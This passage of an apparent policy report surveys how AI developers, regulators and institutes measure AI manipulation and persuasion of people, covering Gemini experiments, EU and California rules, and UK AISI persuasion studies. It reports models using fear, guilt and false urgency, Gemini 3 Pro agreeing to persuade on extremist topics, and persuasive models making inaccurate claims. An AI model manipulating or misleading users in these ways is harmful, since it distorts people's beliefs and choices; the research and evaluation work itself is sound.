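The conversation lasts at least five exchanges. Afterwards the participant rates her view again and is offered ways to act on it. She can sign a petition, donate some or all of a £3 bonus to a campaign group, or both. In finance, participants can ask to see a financial adviser or stake an extra £1 on their investment strategy. In health, they choose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and can then consult a health adviser or exchange part of their bonus for a trial supply.

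Participants believed they had something to lose from these choices, but the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as the researchers revealed at the end. In the policy experiments, participants could not leave the browser window, so they could not look up the campaign group. This design lets researchers study behaviour without causing real losses, but it also removes common defences against manipulation that people have outside the laboratory, such as looking things up or asking a friend.

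The control group is also being persuaded, because the cards it reads are one-sided. The experiments therefore measure how much a conversation persuades people beyond the effect of the cards. The effects would probably be larger in a comparison with people who had read nothing or had read both sides.

### Results from 10,101 participants

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in all three domains in each of three countries, with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

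The table gives their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high among people who talked to the model as among people who read the cards, and a ratio of 1 means they were the same. In each cell, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model with only a hidden goal. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

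| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Switched sides | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Conversations had the largest effects in finance and the smallest in health, and they changed beliefs more than behaviour. In public policy, 46% of the people who started on the other side switched after talking to the model that had only a hidden goal, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. 39% signed a petition after talking to that model, and 34% did after reading the cards. About 15% donated after talking to either version of the model and 12% after reading the cards, a difference that could be due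 to chance.

The very high figure for stronger views in finance is partly due to weak cards. Only 17% of card readers in finance came to hold their existing view more strongly, compared with 47% in public policy and 58% in health. Among people who talked to a model instructed to manipulate, the shares were 49% in finance, 56% in public policy and 59% in health. The model therefore strengthened views least often in finance, and looks most effective there only because the cards strengthened so few people's views. Finance still stands out for the share of people who switched sides. Akbulut and colleagues accept that differences between the cards may explain some of the differences between domains.

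An odds ratio is also a poor measure of harm without the percentage of people who would have acted anyway. The odds ratio of 1.52 for staking money corresponds to an increase from 52% to 62%, or ten more people per hundred. In the invented fraud, the increase from 2% to 3% gives almost the same odds ratio but adds only one victim per hundred, so a threshold set as an odds ratio would not distinguish the two cases.

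In health, the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, against 4.1 in finance, and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's health safeguards may have made it stick closely to its instructions. If so, the health results partly reflect the safeguards, whereas the CCL is about what a model could do without them.

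Participants seem not to have noticed much difference between the two versions of the model. In finance, they rated whether the model's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 out of 5 for both the version instructed to manipulate and the other version.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American groups differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, even though their existing views strengthened less often. The researchers sensibly conclude that results from one country may not apply to another. But these comparisons pool everyone in each country, including the people who only read cards. They show that the groups responded differently to the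 experiment as a whole, but they don't show whether the model's advantage over the cards varied by country.

### Manipulative techniques and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label the conversations for eight manipulative techniques. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. The others included false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

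The researchers had hoped that such counts might predict a model's influence on people, but they conclude that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict how much effect it has. If it did, developers could test models by analysing text, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. In public policy, the version that used techniques more than three times as often had no significantly greater effect. Attacks on other groups and attempts to cast doubt on people or institutions around the participant were associated with more change in belief, but appeals to fear and guilt were not. No technique had a significant association with behaviour.

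The evidence for this is narrower than the size of the study suggests, because the researchers counted techniques only in public policy, where they had checked the automated judge's accuracy. In finance and health, the model was significantly more effective with the explicit instructions on three of the eight outcomes, and the other five showed no significant difference. Manipulative techniques may have worked better in those two areas, but nobody has published the counts needed to check.

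When a language model played the listener instead of a person, the share of replies with a manipulative technique rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit instructions and from 8.8% to 22.3% without them. The simulated listener may have provoked different behaviour, and the researchers also gave the model more freedom to act adversarially when no real person was present. Counts from simulated conversations are therefore a poor estimate of what people would encounter, although they may still be useful for comparing models.

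### Gemini 3 Pro's safety report and later models

The manipulation section of Gemini 3 Pro's November 2025 safety report describes a smaller experiment with 610 people in Britain. 421 of them talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use, while the other 189 read cards. The researchers measured changes in participants' views and their willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

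Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did significantly better than the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly. Google DeepMind wrote that the results did not come near its alert thresholds and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind has not published its alert threshold for manipulation in the framework or the report. Readers can see that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold, but not by how much, and they cannot apply it to the results from the larger study. According to the framework, an alert threshold may draw on expert judgement as well as test scores, so there may not be a single number to publish. A range, or an example of a result that would have triggered an alert, would still help.

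The comparison that found no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro could also easily have missed a real improvement of a few percentage points. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 50% would be about plus or minus seven points, and it would be wider for switching sides, which only some participants could do. If each new model were compared only with the one before, several small improvements could add up without any single comparison showing a significant increase. Comparing every new model with the same older one would reduce this problem.

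Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when only asked to help someone decide. Google DeepMind gave no figures for this increase and said it saw no sign of greater influence on people. Because the CCL is about what a model can achieve, the company based its decision mainly on the experiment with people and did not count the increase as a step towards the threshold.

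The larger study is a reason to want more evidence than the November experiment provided. Judging by the donations and petitions, that experiment tested something like the public-policy task, in one country. Akbulut and colleagues later found larger effects in finance and concluded that results from one domain do not predict results in another. This does not mean that Gemini 3 Pro was above the CCL in finance, since small stakes in an invented fund are far from severe harm. But the published case for releasing it did not cover the domain where it later proved most effective at changing people's minds.

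Google DeepMind has published less about later models. In late July 2026, its web page on frontier safety offered a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, writes that the company ran its framework tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but published only a brief summary. The model reached no alert thresholds beyond those Gemini 3 Pro had reached, which implies that it stayed below the manipulation threshold. No manipulation result for Gemini 4 Argon appears to be public as of early October 2026.

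A missing report does not prove that the company skipped the tests. The framework requires a full assessment of a later version of a model only if its abilities have grown enough to cast doubt on the earlier conclusion, and a small release to trusted testers may not need one. But without published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether each new Gemini model influences people more than the last.

### FAR.AI's tests of willingness to persuade

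FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, reported a much less reassuring result for the same model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, even without a jailbreak (a trick to make a model ignore its safeguards).

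This is compatible with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, because Kowal and colleagues measured whether the model would try to persuade people, while Google DeepMind measured whether people changed their minds. A model could agree to write an argument for an extremist group but convince nobody with it, or refuse every such request and still be highly persuasive on a topic such as pensions.

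The topics also differed. Google DeepMind's participants discussed policies, investments and supplements, because an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers try to radicalise them. King writes that the 10,101-person study did not test safeguards, or manipulation on dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety, which the company tests separately.

FAR.AI's result is harder to reconcile with another part of the Gemini 3 Pro safety report. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects including radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The two groups may have asked for different things or defined harm differently. A calmly argued case for an extremist cause would count as compliance in a test of willingness to persuade, but a classifier for overt harm might not flag it. Google DeepMind has not named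 the testers or published their prompts, so readers cannot check this explanation.

FAR.AI's result does not directly bear on whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the CCL, because the CCL is defined by what a model could do without safeguards. The result would matter a great deal if a later model reached the CCL, because Google DeepMind would then have to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If that model agreed to almost any request to persuade, Google DeepMind would have to rely on monitoring and account bans.

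## Legal duties and the practice of other developers

Google DeepMind set its own manipulation threshold and is free to change it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter, because developers who sign its safety chapter promise to assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation and to set limits. California's frontier AI law has no similar requirement. Most of what Anthropic and xAI have written about manipulation is easier to understand in light of these two sets of rules.

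### The EU definition

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can choose to sign the Code as a way to comply with it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers manipulation. Independent experts drafted it for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. The chairs of the drafting group assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The drafters were particularly concerned about conversations with several exchanges and influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect.

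The Code is broader than Google DeepMind's threshold in two ways. It covers propaganda that someone writes with a model and posts online, which seems to fall outside Google DeepMind's threshold. It also covers the manipulation of a single person, if that person is important enough. For example, a chatbot that misled a finance minister about a bank rescue could qualify even if it never talked to the public.

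The word "strategic" narrows the definition because it suggests that someone, or perhaps the model, is pursuing a plan. A chatbot may reinforce the false beliefs of millions of users without any strategy, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. It is unclear whether the Code covers this, and the glossary doesn't settle it because it defines deception (behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others) but not persuasion or manipulation.

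### What signatories have to do

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; and loss of control. Before putting a model on the market, the developer has to:

1. write scenarios of how the model could lead to the harm;
2. test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
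3. decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety;
4. if it is not, add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

The third step contains the most demanding rule, which requires the developer to define tiers for each risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers may use other criteria for a risk that doesn't suit tiers, but this exception does not apply to the four named risks. A signatory therefore cannot skip tiers for manipulation on the grounds that the science is immature.

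OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* appears to fall short of this rule because it has no tiers for manipulation. However, signatories give the full text of their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these rules, and are allowed to publish only a summary with sensitive details removed. OpenAI could therefore have tiers that the public cannot see, although it has not said that it withheld any.

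The Code does not require experiments with people, and the European Commission's examples of suitable methods include question sets and simulations as well as studies with human participants. However, the standard of rigour for full evaluations includes "external validity", meaning that the results represent how the model behaves outside the test. A developer would struggle to meet this standard with a game in which one model tricks another, unless it showed that the scores predict effects on people. Dementaviciute and colleagues found weak agreement between automated persuasion tests, which suggests that showing this would be difficult.

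Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Access to the versions with the fewest safeguards could matter a great deal for evaluating manipulation, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

### Knowledge of users in the Code

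The Code lists "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" among those that can give rise to systemic risk, and a separate list of propensities includes a tendency to use such capabilities in harmful ways. Neither list mentions inferring what a person is like or predicting what the person will choose. The nearest entry is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", which is about planning and prediction in general.

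The Code's definition of harmful manipulation comes closer to covering human modelling. It mentions personalised targeting, which requires some knowledge of the target. It also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as religion or disability, which a model can exploit only if someone tells it about them or it infers them. A thorough developer might therefore test how accurately its model guesses a user's religion from an ordinary conversation about food or holidays. Such a test would fit the Code, because the Code's lists are not exhaustive and privacy is among the examples of risks that signatories have to consider.

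Nothing obliges a developer to test how much a model can find out about people for itself. A company could satisfy the wording on personalised targeting by giving the model a profile of each participant and measuring whether the tailored messages work better. That would show only how well the model uses information it is given.

### Who signed

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three when the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

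A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the AI Act. If Meta sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to assess and reduce that risk and show by other means that it has done so. But the Act doesn't contain the Code's list of four risks or its rule on tiers, so Meta has more room to argue that manipulation is not a systemic risk of its models.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Anthropic's announcement of its compliance plans, the law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These developers can no longer abandon their frameworks without the public knowing.

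The law's definition of catastrophic risk barely reaches manipulation. The harm has to be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few specified ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
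- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Theft includes theft by false pretences, so a model that swindled people out of more than $1 billion on its own initiative might meet the definition. A human fraudster who used a chatbot to do the same would probably fall outside it, because he would be supervising the chatbot. Political manipulation is excluded unless it leads to deaths or losses on this scale in one of the ways the law specifies. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without testing whether its models change people's minds.

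### Anthropic

Anthropic uses one of its two frameworks, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. When Anthropic announced this framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. The list corresponds closely to California's categories and omits manipulation, although Anthropic had signed the EU Code months earlier.

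By July 2026, Anthropic stated on its transparency page that the same framework also covered harmful manipulation. Anthropic does not explain the addition there, but the most likely reason is the EU Code, since Anthropic now uses the Code's name for the risk and SB 53 does not require the addition. Anthropic also says it uses a tiered system to evaluate models against the framework's risk categories. In its public summary, it does not specify where the tiers for manipulation lie, which tests it uses, or what would happen if a model reached one of the tiers.

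The second framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary. Anthropic says it describes what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. According to the transparency page, its thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in areas such as AI development. The page does not list manipulation. In version 3.2, the April 2026 revision, Anthropic did not add a risk, but it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

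Anthropic therefore treats manipulation as a compliance matter and has not voluntarily set a threshold for it. OpenAI's two frameworks differ in the same way. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) treats such differences between safety and compliance frameworks as evidence of how companies choose which risks to prioritise. The evidence suggests that both companies act on manipulation mainly because the Code requires it, though they may also study it for other reasons. Anthropic says that it also assesses risks to election integrity and researches the emotional effects of AI, without tying either to a threshold.

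Anthropic has tested persuasion on people at least once, in an experiment published in 2024. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read a short argument written by a Claude model or by a person, and rated the claim again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, did not differ significantly from human-written ones in how much they changed participants' ratings. The experiment tested single arguments rather than conversations, and Claude 3 Opus is now several generations old.

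New results would most likely appear in the system card Anthropic publishes with each new family of models, or in the risk report it publishes every three to six months, which outside parties can review. If the tiers for manipulation are measurable, as the Code requires, a short statement of the highest tier each model has reached would be more informative than the current summary.

### xAI

xAI's documents changed in a similar way. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) dealt with two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The version from December, which xAI wrote to comply with SB 53, also had two. In June 2026, xAI (2026) published a framework that follows the EU Code and names four main areas of risk, with harmful manipulation as the fourth.

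The change has had little visible effect so far. xAI defines manipulation risk as the misuse of models with "high manipulative capabilities" in ways that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. It then explains how it addresses weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks in separate sections, but has no section on manipulation. It says it reviews the risk tiers for every category before accepting a risk and has written scenarios for the most significant risks, but it has published neither tiers nor scenarios for manipulation.

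xAI had in fact begun testing for manipulation before it made it a main area of risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, contains a section on harmful manipulation with one test, OpenAI's MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI tested the model without safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability.

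xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did badly on what xAI calls a "particularly simple" benchmark. The logic is sound if the model lost for lack of skill, since a model that cannot do something easy probably cannot do something hard. But there are reasons to doubt that explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, won 73% of its games, and it would be surprising if a much newer model were so much worse at the same skill. The two companies used different opponents, GPT-4o at OpenAI and a version of Grok 3 Mini without step-by-step reasoning at xAI, and they may have instructed the models differently.

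xAI reports only the win rate, so readers cannot tell whether Grok failed to steer its opponent to the codeword or did so too obviously. It also gives no number of games, so the drop from 13% to 8% may be chance. With 100 games for each model, the margin of error on the difference would be more than eight points.

More importantly, a word game between two models has little to do with the danger xAI describes in the same section, that models with a superhuman ability to manipulate people's beliefs could be used for mass disinformation. The manipulation test also has no human baseline, although the biology section of the same card compares Grok with human scores. Still, xAI has published this measurement for two successive models, which is more than most developers do.

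### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Shanghai AI Laboratory

METR compared three published safety frameworks in 2024 and now lists twelve, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Those last three companies published their first versions in February 2025, and none of them made manipulation a tracked risk. Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft and Amazon both covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft also covered advanced autonomy, and Amazon also covered automated AI research.

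These documents predate the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Microsoft and Amazon have since signed it, so they must assess manipulation for any model with systemic risk, whether or not their original frameworks mention it. They can send that assessment to the AI Office and publish only a summary, or nothing if publication isn't necessary to manage the risk. The lack of a public result is therefore weaker evidence of inaction by Microsoft and Amazon than by Meta, which has not signed the Code.

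None of the twelve frameworks comes from a company in mainland China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. The framework includes persuasion and manipulation, and sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are fit for routine release. Developers should strengthen safeguards and control who has access once a model crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, and should suspend development or release once it crosses a "red line".

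The Laboratory applied these lines to a range of recent models and put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, because they influenced people effectively. No model crossed a red line for any risk. This is not necessarily more worrying than Google DeepMind's finding a few months later that Gemini 3 Pro had not come near its alert threshold, because the two organisations set their thresholds at different levels. Google's threshold is an early warning of severe harm, whereas a model can apparently reach the Laboratory's yellow line simply by being persuasive. The Laboratory has no power over most of the companies whose models it tested, so its lines are only recommendations to them.

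### Outside testers

Developers choose their own tests of manipulation, and most publish few results, so independent testing could fill part of the gap. FAR.AI's study of willingness to persuade is one example. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has gone further by setting up a permanent record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Harmful manipulation is one of its four areas of catastrophic risk, alongside chemical weapons, biological weapons and loss of control.

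One of the benchmarks, Dark Patterns, is named after design tricks that push users towards something they did not intend, such as a chatbot making someone feel guilty for ending a conversation. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026, scored 30.7%. If the score is calculated like the tracker's cheating scores, it is the share of test cases in which the model used such a trick, so lower is better.

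On that reading, Dark Patterns measures propensity and so complements Google's threshold. It would show how often a model tries to steer users without being told to, but not whether users give in.

Gray Swan says that it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result, which would provide regular measurement by an outside party. Coverage is still uneven, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which protects the scores but makes them harder for others to check. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. The article's "Manipulation" section covers prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model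 reads. The target of this manipulation is the model, so those figures do not measure influence on people.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and several universities ran a broader test, described in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models and had another model judge them on 809 measures of good or bad behaviour towards users. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful.

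This suggests that a model's general helpfulness is a poor guide to whether it treats users well. The benchmark covers far more than manipulation, however, so the overall score could hide a serious weakness in one area. The total works out to six conversations per measure for each model, too few to score any single behaviour reliably. In 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, most of the human experts agreed with the automated judge, so the labels are reasonably good. But the users were simulated, and the results cover the models' behaviour, not its effects on people.

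### How the developers compare

The table gives the position of each developer on manipulation, using the four levels of monitoring.

| Developer and document | Status of manipulation | Type of test | Human participants | Published threshold | Level of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Critical Capability Level, labelled exploratory | Randomised experiments; counts of manipulative techniques | Yes | Yes, in words; no figures | Threshold with consequences |
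| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Named risk without tiers | Opinion surveys, rated replies and games between models, up to early 2025 | Yes, in the earlier tests | No, since April 2025 | Regular measurement without a threshold up to 2025; no later commitment to publish scores |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework* | Named risk; absent from the voluntary policy's thresholds | Experiment with short written arguments, 2024 | Yes, in 2024 | Tiers mentioned, but not described in the public summary | One-off study; higher if a tier for manipulation carries a fixed response |
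| xAI, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* | One of four main risks, without its own section | MakeMeSay | No | No | Regular measurement without a threshold |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (first version) | Not a tracked risk | None found | None found | No | No public measurement found |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* (first version) | Not a tracked risk, but the EU Code requires an assessment | None found | None found | No | No public measurement found |
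| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (first version) | Not a tracked risk, but the EU Code requires an assessment | None found | None found | No | No public measurement found |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | Tracked risk with yellow and red lines | Tests of influence by many developers' models | Yes | Yes, as a recommendation to developers | One-off study |

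## What government institutes measure about influence on people

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run some of the largest published experiments on AI persuasion. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists human influence as one of six risk areas, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and societal resilience. The institute's Human Influence team studies deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that people do not notice.

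The team works mainly through experiments with human participants. Gausen says testing the model alone is not enough because the effect of a reply depends on who reads it and what they already believed, how long they have been talking to the model, and the setting. The same argument for a wealth tax, for example, may convince one voter and annoy another. By December 2025 the team had studied nearly 100,000 people, about 77,000 of them in a single project on political persuasion.

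### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

That project appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points.

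The researchers varied the size of the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about the participant.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
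| Extra training on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.26, not significant |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The figure for size comes mostly from open models that the team had trained in the same way, so little else differed between them. Among commercial models, which developers train in different and undisclosed ways, size had no reliable link to persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), though both are probably much larger.

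The second model in the table is a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies, and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest computing power could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one from the year before, without its developer's safeguards. The University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, also attributes gains in persuasion to extra training on successful conversations, but the paper found no significant gain from it.

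Of the eight sets of instructions, the one that told the model to present facts and evidence worked best. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two strategies that depend on knowing the listener did worse than the plain instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to that person's values.

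### The cost in accuracy

The team used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from these conversations, and tested its ratings against those of two professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate. Accuracy fell with several of the changes that made models more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

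The evidence suggests that models do not persuade by lying. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to make more claims runs out of reliable facts and starts to use weaker ones. But among the open models that the researchers trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

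### Debaters, canvassers and a charity

AISI next tested whether skilled people could do better than the models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants. The participants chatted by text with a person or a model, and the researchers did not tell them which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten British policies, which the debaters had picked as those they could argue best. The most persuasive people in each skilled group won up to £1,000.

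| Human persuaders | Number | Experience or preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
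| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their one-point improvement could be due to chance.

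The models' advantage came largely from speed. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the slower models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much as those two ratings.

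This is evidence that the models didn't win by reading people better than a champion debater does, because some of their lead should then have survived the limit. It isn't conclusive, since a short message also leaves less room to act on any insight into the listener. But the human conversations support the same conclusion. Persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more effective than those who relied on facts.

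Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the model raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. The researchers describe the model as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is quite uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of about 15p is more certain. Canvassers may also be much less persuasive in a text chat, where they can't use their voice or physical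 presence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the earlier *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The effect of a single conversation seems to fade over months, and AISI has not yet tested whether the effects of repeated political conversations accumulate.

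### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most persuasion tests record opinions because opinions are easy to ask about. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A short conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

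Across the conditions in each experiment, there was no significant correlation between the chatbot's effect on opinion and its effect on signing. Instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition but the worst of eight for getting people to sign it, although it still added 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model choose among all the techniques, added 23.7 points.

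These results are a good reason not to use opinion scores to predict what people will do. A developer that tested its model only on opinions could pick the wrong version as the more dangerous one. But the results don't establish that opinions and actions are unrelated. One correlation compares fifteen conditions and the other only eight, and the eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

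### Who is more susceptible

In AISI's results, people's existing views affect how far their opinions move more than their personal characteristics do. In the *Science* study, people who began by disagreeing moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. They had further to move, which probably explains part of the difference. In the contest with human persuaders, 48% of those who had opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

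For the same contest, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics of the participants affected AI's lead over humans. Only participants' initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue made a significant difference. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures measure how much more persuasive AI was than a human, which is not quite the same as susceptibility to AI, because a group that anyone could persuade might show a small lead.

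In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to mobilise its existing supporters without changing anyone's mind, and a test that measured only opinions would miss most of the effect.

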